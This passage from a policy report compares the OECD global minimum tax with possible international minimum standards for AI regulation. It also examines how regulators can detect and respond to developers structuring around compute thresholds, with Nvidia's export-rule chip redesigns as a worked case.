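The first evidence on how companies behaved appeared in July 2026. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper, used the 2024 accounts of groups just above and just below €750 million in revenue. The researchers compared the change in effective tax rates between the larger and smaller groups, and estimated that the minimum tax raised the larger groups' rate by 1.7 percentage points. They found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

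The advisory firm Taxand points out that the study used the tax rate in companies' published accounts, which differs from the rate the rules calculate for each country, and that it could not separate the effects of the three ways of collecting the tax. Groups close to the threshold may also behave differently from those that earn a hundred times as much. And if some groups keep their revenue just below €750 million to stay outside the rules, comparing smaller groups with larger ones no longer isolates the rules' effect.

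The working paper also did not measure profit shifting, but the OECD (2026) used a separate model to estimate that the tax would reduce it by 22.6% to 44.6%, compared with a world without the tax. This range is plausible because the tax removes about half of the gain in the software example, but nobody has yet observed such a fall. In the same model, effective tax rates rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points in investment hubs, the low-tax countries through which multinationals route much of their investment, and by 2.8 to 3.7 points on average across all countries.

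Revenue is easier to compare with earlier promises.

| Estimate | Extra revenue a year | Share of global corporate tax | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023, reported by Michel | – | 9% | Forecast |
| EU Tax Observatory, 2023, reported by Fortune (2023) | About $136 billion, or $270 billion without loopholes | Less than 5%, or nearly 10% | Forecast |
| OECD, 2024, reported by Thomas and Michel | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% | Forecast |
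| OECD, July 2026, reported by EY (2026) | $91–155 billion | 3.2–5.4% | Forecast, with the American exemption |
| OECD, July 2026, reported by Thomas | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% | Estimate from 2024 accounts, before the exemption |

The forecast from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group that wanted a stricter tax, was closer to actual revenue than the OECD's. The group blamed loopholes for halving the revenue. The first year is not a fair test of long-run forecasts, especially since many countries had not yet adopted the tax. But the OECD has also lowered its long-run forecast, so a slow start explains only part of the shortfall.

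### Verdicts from supporters and opponents

Supporters point out that governments raised revenue without any visible loss of jobs, and that the system survived an American attempt to break it. The Fair Tax Foundation gives its verdict in the title of *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking*. Zorka Milin, a transparency campaigner quoted by the International Bar Association, says the January package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. RegFollower, a tax news site, reports harsher criticism from others, who say that the package exempts powerful multinationals and locks in billions in lost revenue, and that the momentum for reform is moving from the OECD to the United Nations.

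Opponents think the tax does too much damage for what it achieves. Michel expects investment to fall later. He combines the 1.7-point rise in tax rates with other researchers' estimates of how investment responds to tax, and forecasts a fall of about 8%. This probably overstates the fall in physical investment because, as he notes, the exclusion grows when a company builds more. The compliance costs are more certain. A study published by the Tax Foundation estimates them at up to €865 million a year, or about 1% of the tax's worldwide revenue, although the study appears to cover only companies in the EU.

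Michel also argues that a global system was unnecessary because countries could each have taxed their own companies' foreign profits, as the United States had done since 2017 without an agreement. Tax rates rose most among groups whose home country had adopted the income inclusion rule. Some countries could have acted alone, but a small country that does so gives its companies a reason to move their headquarters. Ireland would also have had little reason to charge its multinationals 15% if no other government had been ready to collect the difference.

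Vella calls the minimum tax's effect on the system "at best, mixed" and blames the choice of policy rather than how negotiators carried it out. Countries still tax profits mainly where companies place their activities and assets. Companies can move both, so as long as rates differ, they have a reason to do so and governments have a reason to compete. Vella favours reforms that would tax companies where their customers are, because a company can't easily move its customers. He fears that such a change will now be harder because governments have spent years building the minimum tax on top of the old system.

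## Building a shared minimum for AI rules on the tax model

The minimum tax does not need every government's consent, because if one country declines to collect the top-up, another can. AI law has no such arrangement, so if a developer's home country has no AI law, each country where it trains or sells must decide alone how far to pursue the developer. A group of governments could instead agree on a minimum set of duties and on who acts when the home government does not.

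Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a shared minimum for AI rules modelled on BEPS or the minimum tax. Writers who discuss tax and AI mostly ask how to tax the industry. Latif (2024), in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda*, argues that the BEPS measures suit traditional businesses and may not fully fit companies that depend on data. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the minimum tax to collect more from the most profitable companies.

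Some writers on AI rules use tax to describe the problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that countries sceptical of AI risks may attract developers with lax rules, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low tax rates. The United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* recalls merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 designs for international bodies. The mapping from tax to AI below is new analysis that relies on two published proposals, one that applies the tax approach to online content and one that would certify countries' AI regulation.

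### Content moderation on the tax model

Garbarino, in *The International Tax Regulatory Approach as a Model for Platform Content Moderation*, finds the same weakness in international tax and content moderation rules. A platform can set up in a country with loose rules and serve users in a country with strict ones, much as a multinational can book its profit in one country and sell in another. Garbarino thinks governments cannot solve either problem if each regulates only within its own borders.

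His remedy is "global minimum moderation". Each large platform's home country would hold the platform to a minimum standard everywhere it operates, and countries would recognise one another's standards. Other countries could still add their own rules. The minimum would mainly cover procedure, such as how a platform responds to a notice that a post is illegal.

Garbarino would begin with the smallest group of countries that could have the largest effect, an approach known as minilateralism. This suits frontier AI because most leading developers are based in the United States or China, but for the same reason the plan fails if those countries refuse. Garbarino argues that a home country benefits from taxing its own multinationals whatever other countries do, because it collects the money. Cui disputes this even for tax, and a country that regulates its own AI developers collects no revenue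 by doing so. The United States, home to many of the largest multinationals, won an exemption from most of the minimum tax. A shared minimum for AI rules therefore needs a backstop that countries where developers sell their products can use if the home countries refuse.

Garbarino also identifies three differences between tax and content moderation. Moderation has to respect free speech. A tax question is closed once some country has collected the money, while several countries may have a continuing interest in the same content. And tax officials do not have to judge what information means. Free speech matters less for AI safety, since a duty to protect a model from theft rarely limits what anyone may say. The other two differences still apply, because a regulator must judge whether a developer's tests were good enough, and other countries may disagree.

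### The parts of a floor for AI

| Part of the tax system | Counterpart for AI | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions of a group and its profit | Shared ways to count compute, affiliates and incidents | Three American states share most definitions; the EU's compute threshold is ten times lower |
| 15% minimum rate | A short list of duties, such as testing before release, protecting model weights and reporting incidents | National and state laws that partly overlap |
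| Country-by-country reports | One confidential report on where a developer trains, runs and offers each covered model | Separate reports to separate regulators |
| Peer review | Officials from other countries check the law and how the regulator enforces it | Examples in aviation, shipping and finance |
| Top-up tax that another country can collect | Missing duties that another country can impose as a condition of sale | The EU imposes its own duties on foreign sellers |

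The tax rules also set the order in which countries act. Without a similar order for AI, a developer might face three sets of inspectors asking for the same tests. The country where the developer trains its models could come first, because its officials can visit the data centre. If that country does not apply the shared minimum, responsibility would pass to the parent company's country, and then to the countries where the developer sells.

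This order gives a home government a reason to adopt the floor even though doing so brings in no revenue. If it refuses, foreign regulators will question its developers and may learn their technical secrets. If it adopts the floor, its own officials do the questioning and tell other countries only what they need to know. It is hard to say how strongly this would motivate a government, since it could also tell its developers not to cooperate with foreign regulators.

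Peer review could begin with light monitoring. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a range of options, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Private certifiers could do some of the technical work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that international networks already help countries accept one another's certificates for other products, but says these networks must be extended to AI. Reviewers would still have to check whether the home government acts when a developer fails.

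### Certifying countries instead of developers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using access to markets to enforce minimum AI standards. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set the standards with the help of national regulators, then certify countries, not individual developers, that had written them into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from a country without a certificate, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips.

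If a developer in an uncertified country tried to sell a chatbot abroad, member countries would block it, however careful the developer had been. Members could also refuse a car designed with the developer's model, even if the car maker was in a certified country. The developer's business customers would therefore have a reason to choose a model from a certified country.

Trager and colleagues sketch what a certified country's law might contain. It would require licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Small countries that could not afford a technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their developers, but would impose any penalties themselves.

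The design borrows from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits countries against them, but it cannot ground an airline. The United States can enforce those standards by barring foreign airlines whose home regulator falls short. Ports can likewise detain or turn away ships from countries that fail to meet maritime standards.

An import ban costs the country that imposes it, so each member would prefer to leave enforcement to others. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes two approaches to this problem. In the basic approach, each member chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong approach, a country must put the restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. A member that trades freely with an uncertified country then risks losing access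 to the other members' markets.

The strong version is harder to start, and Trager and colleagues admit that it could collapse if a few large markets left. The American exemption from the minimum tax shows how that might begin. If the United States refused certification, the other members would have to choose between blocking most of the leading models and granting an exception.

Trager and colleagues take encouragement from results in other fields, but the evidence is mixed. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of that improvement. The Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering, reported that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that pressure can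 change countries' laws, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering declined.

The bans would also have to survive a challenge under world trade law, which lets countries restrict trade to protect life or security but not as disguised protection for their own industry. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to survive if they reduce the risk and no reasonably available alternative restricts trade less. A ban on a dangerous model seems easier to defend than a ban on a car whose designers used the model.

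### A developer whose home country has no rules

Suppose a developer has its headquarters and data centres in a country without an AI law. It earns $700 million a year, of which 40% comes from country A, 30% from country B, and the rest from its home country and other countries without AI laws. Half its revenue is profit. Meeting the shared minimum costs $120 million a year, and the same work meets the requirements of both A and B. These figures are invented.

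| Who requires the floor | Revenue at risk | Profit at risk | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | Ignore the floor |
| B only | $210 million | $105 million | Leave B |
| A only | $280 million | $140 million | Comply |
| A and B | $490 million | $245 million | Comply |

The developer would rather leave if the duties cost more than the profit at risk. When B acts alone, it loses the product and gains little safety, because the developer keeps training the same models at home. A can enforce this floor alone, but if the cost rose to $150 million, A would need B's help.

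B also has a reason to let A act alone. If A requires the developer to protect its models from theft, people in B are safer too, and B avoids a dispute with the developer's home government. If both governments reason this way, neither will act. The strong version of certification is meant for this case, since B would lose its own certificate if it kept buying from the developer.

This result holds only if the same compliance work satisfies both countries. If A and B each required their own separate $120 million of work, the developer would comply in A and leave B. Common definitions and mutual recognition therefore make the shared minimum easier to enforce as well as cheaper to meet.

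If only one country applies the undertaxed profits rule to a group, that country can collect the whole top-up tax, even if it accounts for a small part of the group's sales. A safety regulator's influence depends much more on how much the developer would lose by leaving its market, so a shared minimum for AI rules needs at least one large market to adopt it.

### Enforcement costs money instead of raising it

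Probably the most serious weakness in the comparison is that a country gains revenue by collecting a top-up tax but not by blocking an AI developer. In the software example, the country that collected the top-up received $11.64 million a year. If country B blocks the developer, its treasury receives nothing and its customers lose a product they were paying $210 million for. Businesses in B will ask their government to make an exception, and the people the ban protects may never know they were at risk.

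Governments could charge developers for supervision, as New York does, and share the fees with countries that carry out inspections. The fees would cover the regulator's budget, but not the loss to customers when a developer withdraws, so they would help most with duties that developers are willing to accept. For expensive duties, a shared minimum needs either a penalty for member countries that fail to enforce it or members that value the safety enough to bear the cost.

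### Safety duties have no common rate

A country that taxes a company at 3% is 12 percentage points below a 15% minimum. Regulators have no similar way to calculate how far a country's AI law falls below a minimum. One country might require independent audits but no incident reports, while another requires the reports but no audits. Officials could score each duty and add up the scores, but a country could then reach the minimum by adopting several easy duties and leaving out the demanding one.

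A better method is to list the duties and check each separately. If the developer's home country requires incident reports but not outside testing, a country where it sells would accept the reports and require only the tests. This top-up resembles the tax more closely than certification does, because the developer has to supply only what is missing.

Certification creates a notch for whole countries, because a country that meets nine standards out of ten could lose as much trade as one that meets none. Careful developers in the first country would lose their customers just as careless ones would. This puts useful pressure on the government, but it may also lead careful developers to move. Trager and colleagues mention that members could monitor individual foreign developers directly, but worry that this would make certificates less valuable. Even so, an exception for developers that meet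 the standards their country doesn't seems worthwhile, at least while few countries are certified.

Any threshold in the shared minimum also lets countries compete below it. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* estimates that more than €300 billion of multinationals' profits remain outside the minimum tax, and low-tax countries can still offer those companies a lower rate. A country could do the same for AI by meeting the minimum for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and advertising that it imposes no duties on models below that threshold. This would matter little if the threshold matched the danger well, but it would matter more as training becomes more efficient.

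The shared minimum would probably not apply to military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries' AI rules frequently exclude defence and national security, as the EU AI Act does for systems sold exclusively for those purposes. Trager and colleagues also exclude systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence use. Any shared text should keep the word "exclusively", because otherwise a developer could sell one copy of a model to an army and claim the exclusion for the copies it sells to everyone else.

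### Harm can come before the first sale

A tax authority can collect unpaid tax two years late, with interest, but a safety regulator cannot undo an attack. Attacks can also happen during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in did. If a country can only refuse a product, its only influence over a developer that has not yet asked to sell one is the prospect of future sales.

A developer that publishes its model's weights for free may have no sales to lose. A country could forbid its companies from using the weights, but criminals would ignore the ban. A developer might also keep its model private and sell only what the model produces. The import ban in the certification proposal would cover those products, but customs officers would struggle to tell which software or medicine came from an uncertified model. Timber certifiers trace wood from the forest to the shop, and Trager and colleagues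 note that technical methods exist for tracing digital goods. Those methods work better when the producer cooperates.

Controls on the models themselves can affect people they were not aimed at. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a company that could not restrict access by nationality at short notice, partly because some of the foreigners concerned were working legally in the United States, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. A backstop announced months before it takes effect on a fixed date would give developers time to separate customers by country.

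Restrictions on chips apply before training begins, earlier than restrictions on products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would limit other countries' access to the most advanced AI chips. This could constrain even a developer that never sells anything. The United States came close to such a system in January 2025, when the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for exports of AI technology and gave 18 close allies preferential access. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

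*Governing Through the Cloud* also considers making a country's access to chips depend on its oversight of computing, but says this carries significant risks. A country cut off from chips has a stronger reason to develop its own. Chip controls also give most of the power to the few countries that make the chips or the machines needed to produce them. The controls don't restrict developers in those countries or affect chips that a developer already owns. They could therefore supplement a condition on market access but not replace it.

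### The case against a common floor

A floor could make a bad rule permanent, because changing it would require many governments to agree again. Thresholds can become outdated quickly. For the licensing threshold in the certification proposal, Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 operations in 2023, as an example. That is a tenth of the EU threshold, which experts have already asked the European Commission to update. Trager and colleagues said that the number would need adjusting and wanted a technical body to revise the standards regularly. But the Commission's hesitation over its own threshold suggests that a body with the power to revise a rule may not use it.

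Even national laws may be too slow. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that by the time a statute takes effect, the market may have moved on to the next generation of systems and risks. It favours independent certification and reports that in June Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for private organisations that verify whether AI systems meet safety objectives set by the state.

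A detailed shared minimum might prevent programmes like Connecticut's. Nobody yet knows whether private verifiers do better than government inspectors, and it is easier to find out if some places try each. Requiring government inspection everywhere would end that comparison, so the minimum could instead require a competent test by someone independent of the developer.

Opponents of tax harmonisation also doubt that competition between countries does much harm. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants governments to abandon the minimum tax. It reports that average corporate tax rates in OECD countries fell from about 47% in 1980 to roughly 23% in 2023, while revenue from the tax stayed stable or rose. It concludes that the predicted race to the bottom "never arrived". But rates did fall by about half, and revenue held up because the profits subject to tax grew. Growth in the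 AI industry would not make up for weaker safety standards in the same way, because nobody would be safer if twice as many developers each did half as much testing.

A small group of rich countries might also set the minimum to suit its own developers. Garbarino acknowledges that poorer countries could see minilateralism as a "club of the powerful". Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier developers to have seats on the IAIO's board, while countries with such developers might have more influence. The extra influence may be necessary to get those countries to join, but it gives them some power to keep the standards low.

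### The case for a common floor

Supporters of a shared minimum fear that without one, countries will weaken their rules to keep or attract developers. Trager and colleagues argue that a team that takes time to make its model safe may lose to one that doesn't. A national law can prevent this among domestic competitors, but not among competitors in different countries.

Much of the hypothetical company's loss from the 30-day wait discussed earlier would come from customers who bought a rival's model instead. If every large market required the same wait, the rivals would have to wait too, and many of those customers would still be there after 30 days. A country can therefore adopt a stricter rule with less harm to companies when others adopt it at the same time.

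So far, a race among governments to weaken AI rules is mostly a prediction, and research on pollution rules gives it only modest support. But a government can weaken a bill simply because it believes developers who threaten to leave, even without evidence that they would. A shared minimum would make that threat less convincing.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the minimum tax shows that progress is still possible when cooperation on many other economic matters is failing. It advises governments to build momentum and not to insist on a perfect agreement. The tax had the advantage of raising money, so AI negotiators should expect slower progress on any duty that is expensive to enforce.

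The arguments on both sides favour a shared minimum with few rules. It makes most sense for duties that protect people in other countries, such as securing model weights, testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. Countries have less need to agree on rules about hiring software or chatbots in schools, because most of the harm stays within the country that chose the rule, and each country can experiment without much risk to others.

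### Where international talks stand

Governments have made more progress on arranging talks than on agreeing on obligations. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (July 2025), Bayer wrote that a binding agreement among the major powers remained "out of sight" and that the differences between the United States and the EU had deepened. New alliances were forming around each of them, which could favour groups of similar countries over a single global minimum.

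The United Nations has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is to run for several years. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, was written before the first meeting and advised governments to aim for a shared roadmap. It also recommended regional consultations, so that countries affected by AI would have a say alongside those that build it. A roadmap could be a step towards a shared minimum, but it would not oblige any country to enforce one.

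Smaller agreements may come sooner. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the IAIO and use their trade policies to draw in others. Researchers have begun to track some of what these agreements would need. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses whether countries have signed cooperation arrangements on AI, belong to networks that recognise one another's certificates, and review foreign AI services before or after they enter the market.

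A national law can already let the regulator keep a list of foreign duties that it accepts as equivalent to its own, so drafters don't have to wait for any of these talks. A developer that has met a listed duty at home would submit the same evidence, and would have to do new work only where its home country requires less. The regulator should be able to remove a duty from the list if the other country stops enforcing it. Two countries with such laws could recognise each other's testing without a treaty, and a third could join by passing a similar law.

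## Detecting gaming after a rule takes effect and responding to it

Once a law is in force, the regulator will find some developers just outside its scope and must decide whether that matters. A developer that conceals training is evading the law, which calls for inspections and penalties. Avoidance is harder to recognise, because a developer can avoid the law while reporting everything accurately, and the facts it reports often have an innocent explanation.

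### Signs of gaming and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reported compute just below a threshold | The budget ran out, the model stopped improving, or the developer found a cheaper method | The training plan from before the run, and the reasons for stopping |
| A new subsidiary or a sale of part of the business shortly before a law applies | Investors asked for it, or it was part of a merger | Board papers, and who runs the business afterwards |
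| A release with a new label, such as "experimental" or "specialised" | The product is unfinished or serves a narrow market | The number of users and what they do with it |
| A developer stops publishing compute figures | Competitors could learn from them | A confidential report to the regulator |
| Only training runs above a threshold move abroad | Only those runs need such a large data centre | Prices and power supply at the sites the developer considered |

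A regulator that treats these signs as proof will mostly accuse innocent developers. Suppose it monitors 40 models, and the developers of four are gaming the rule. A sign appears in three of those four cases and in nine of the other 36. The regulator would make 12 accusations, and nine of them would be false.

Records made before a training run ends can help distinguish gaming from an ordinary decision to stop. If a company planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 0.99 × 10^26, just below a threshold of 10^26, its training charts will show whether the model was still improving. Drafters could require developers of any model above half the threshold to keep the original plan and a short note on why the run ended.

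### Why a few dozen models cannot show bunching

Suppose that 40 models used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Without a rule, they would spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. The band from 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^26 makes up 4.8% of the range, so it should contain about two models, but the regulator finds four.

Four models in the band is twice the expected number, but chance alone would put at least that many there about 13% of the time. The same doubling would be much stronger evidence in a larger sample.

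| Models in the range | Expected in the band | Found | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| 200 | 10 | 19 | Less than 1% |
| 4,000 | 194 | 388 | Practically zero |

Detection is harder in practice because nobody knows how models would have been distributed without the rule. Economists estimate this distribution from the many firms further from a threshold, but with only 40 models there is very little data to use. Compute figures are also imprecise. The European Commission accepts a 30% error, so a model reported at 0.9 × 10^26 could have used anything from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^26, a range much wider than the band.

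If analysts are right that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, the statistics may become useful around that time. Until then, a regulator has to examine cases one at a time.

### How Nvidia designed chips around the export rules

The fullest case from the AI industry is Nvidia's workaround, mentioned earlier, for the American chip export rules of October 2022, though it involves export controls on a chip maker rather than safety duties on a model developer. According to eeNews Europe, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted a chip only if it could both perform 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

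Nvidia's A100 met both tests for restriction. By early November, Chinese sellers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, quotes an analyst who called it "a repackaged A100" but said the slower connection was a clear downgrade for data centres that link thousands of chips. Nvidia had about $400 million of sales in one quarter at stake, and said openly that the A800 met the government's test for export. It also made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800. Fortune (2023) described the changes as "a clever tweak" followed by a fresh label for the Chinese market.

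BIS rewrote the tests on October 17, 2023. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced the removal of the data-exchange test, so the feature that Nvidia had adjusted would no longer affect whether a chip was restricted. BIS kept the performance test but expressed it differently, multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The old limit of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers became 600 × 8 = 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the limit. The A800 had the same processing speed, so it got the same score.

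BIS's 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, adds a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. It restricts a chip with a score of at least 1,600 if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip of 250 square millimetres that scores 1,600 has a density of 6.4, so the rule restricts it even though it would take three of them to reach the main limit of 4,800. Export Compliance Daily reports that officials expected the density test to capture the A800 and H800, although from the arithmetic, dropping the data-exchange test appears to have been enough to capture the A800.

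The rule took effect on November 17, and earlier for Nvidia's strongest data-centre chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its published specifications gave it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter set of controls began. The rule's tests also did not measure how fast a chip reads from its memory. The H20 did this very quickly, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

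In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) notes that Nvidia had designed this product line to comply with the earlier rules. The requirement also applied to AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025).

US policy then loosened. The government allowed some H20 deliveries in August 2025, according to the Romanian site Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia*, which cites Nvidia. In January 2026, BIS (2026) replaced its presumption against sales with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit, and had memory speeds below a set figure. The change covered the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*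 reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. China had also been restricting H200 imports.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS asked for comments on this in October 2023, but its rule took effect only on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese parents access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. That is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). To prevent companies from avoiding the limit by splitting chips between sites, the rule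 adds together the scores of "linked data centers" that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The first version failed because a chip had to meet both tests, so Nvidia could change whichever feature cost it less. The heavier state duties also apply only when a company meets both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a drafter should estimate how cheaply a company could get below each one.

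BIS took about a year to restrict Nvidia's A800 chip, 18 months to restrict the H20 and three years to restrict remote access. A regulator of AI models may need longer because many developers do not publish how much compute they use. Chip sellers advertise their products' specifications, so journalists spotted the A800 within weeks.

### Reporting duties below the main threshold

The 2023 export rule also required exporters of certain chips just below the main limit to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether they needed a licence. An AI law could similarly require a short confidential report on any model trained with more than, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold in the state laws. The regulator would still have a record of the hypothetical company's shortened run, and the company would have to cut its run by more than half to avoid filing.

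This second threshold would also be a notch, but few companies would weaken a model to avoid a form that takes a few days to complete. The reports would also show where models cluster and how capable the small ones are. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, say that a compute threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. A regulator can't update it sensibly if it only sees models above the threshold.

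Reports don't impose safety duties, so a regulator that finds a dangerous model below the threshold needs another power.

### Designating a model below the threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission decide that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, capability test results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

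The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation of a model below the threshold. It has used a comparable power under the Digital Markets Act, for Apple's iPadOS, but in that case it could rely on published user numbers, which are harder to dispute than tests of an AI model's capabilities.

Designation doesn't depend on why a model is below the threshold. The regulator can impose the same duties on developers whose models pose the same risk, whether they used distillation, shortened the training run or made a real efficiency gain, and it never has to prove a motive. This makes designation the best response to most gaps in compute accounting.

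A designation can cover close substitutes as well as the named product. According to Nvidia's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the notice it received about the H20 covered that chip and any other "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Renaming the chip or slightly changing its design would therefore not have taken it outside the notice. A regulator designating an AI model could likewise include later models from the same developer that do as well on the same tests.

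### Revising the threshold on a schedule

If many models need designating, the threshold is probably wrong. Neither the Commission's power to amend its threshold nor California's yearly review guarantees a revision. A law could require the regulator to publish a yearly decision on the threshold, with reasons, even when it makes no change. That would make it harder for the regulator to delay an unpopular change by doing nothing.

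Companies told BIS that a longer delay before the 2022 rule took effect would help them understand and comply with it. BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. AI developers might similarly hurry to finish training before a lower threshold applied. If the new threshold covered every model still in use on the starting date, regardless of when it was trained, a legislature could give developers time to prepare without rewarding that rush.

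Raising a threshold should be as easy as lowering it. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary duties based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

### General anti-avoidance rules

Designation adds duties to a particular model, but it doesn't help much when a developer rearranges its companies or contracts in a way the drafter never considered. Tax law deals with such arrangements through a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to obtain a benefit the law did not intend. The EU's version applies to arrangements without "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". Lawyers call this looking at economic substance, or what an arrangement changed apart from its legal treatment.

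Two Supreme Court of Canada decisions show how well such a rule works. In *Deans Knight* (2023), a company had about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions. It would have lost most of them if an investor had acquired control, which the law measured by votes. The investor acquired most of the company's equity by value and extensive contractual powers, but kept its votes below a majority. The court disallowed the deductions because the investor had obtained the equivalent of control.

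In *Alta Energy* (2021), however, the government lost its challenge to a Luxembourg company that had used a tax treaty to avoid Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million. The majority held that the treaty's negotiators had chosen the exemption knowing that companies with few ties to Luxembourg might use it. Canada strengthened its anti-avoidance rule in 2024, and a lack of economic substance now counts as a sign of abuse. The two cases suggest that courts will protect a provision's purpose when they can identify it, but will not undo a legislature's deliberate choice. They don't show how often such challenges succeed.

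An AI regulator could expect similar results. A court might disregard a contract that moves $250 million of revenue to a distributor if the developer still sets the prices, deals with the customers and bears the losses. It would probably not disregard a training run that stopped at 0.99 × 10^26 operations, because the model is in fact below the threshold the legislature chose.

Courts sometimes reach the same result without a general rule. Yew and colleagues describe a carmaker that imported vehicles as passenger cars to pay a lower tax, then removed the seats and classified them as light trucks. They say the carmaker was Chrysler, but the best-known dispute involved Ford, which lost in a federal appeals court in 2019.

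An AI version should impose duties from the date of the decision, since pre-release tests can't be ordered once a model has been released. It could also require the developer to test a model already in use, and to withdraw it if the results are bad.

### Making companies disclose avoidance schemes

A general rule is useful only if the authorities learn about the arrangement. DAC6, a 2018 EU directive, requires tax advisers to report cross-border arrangements that show certain "hallmarks", usually within 30 days. These include a fee that depends on the tax saved and a promise to keep the scheme secret. A report does not mean that the arrangement is unlawful. National authorities exchange the reports, so if an adviser sells the same scheme in several countries, all of them can see it.

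The United Kingdom has required similar disclosures since 2004. In 2012, its National Audit Office found that the disclosures had helped the tax authority change the law to close gaps and had made large accounting firms less active in selling schemes. But promoters had still disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and the authority had a backlog of about 41,000 cases.

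The backlog would matter less in AI, where a regulator might receive only a handful of reports a year. The reporting duty should fall on developers, because there is no market of advisers selling ready-made schemes to avoid AI laws. This would also avoid conflict with lawyers' duty of confidentiality, which led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down part of DAC6 in 2022. Hallmarks for AI could include ending a training run early to stay below a threshold, or adopting a new licensing arrangement that takes a developer's revenue below one.

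Developers need a reason to report arrangements that may be gaming a rule. Canada's 2024 tax changes added a penalty for abusive avoidance of 25% of the tax benefit, but taxpayers who disclose the arrangement in time are exempt. An AI law could similarly let the regulator decide whether a disclosed arrangement is acceptable and treat an undisclosed one as a breach.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

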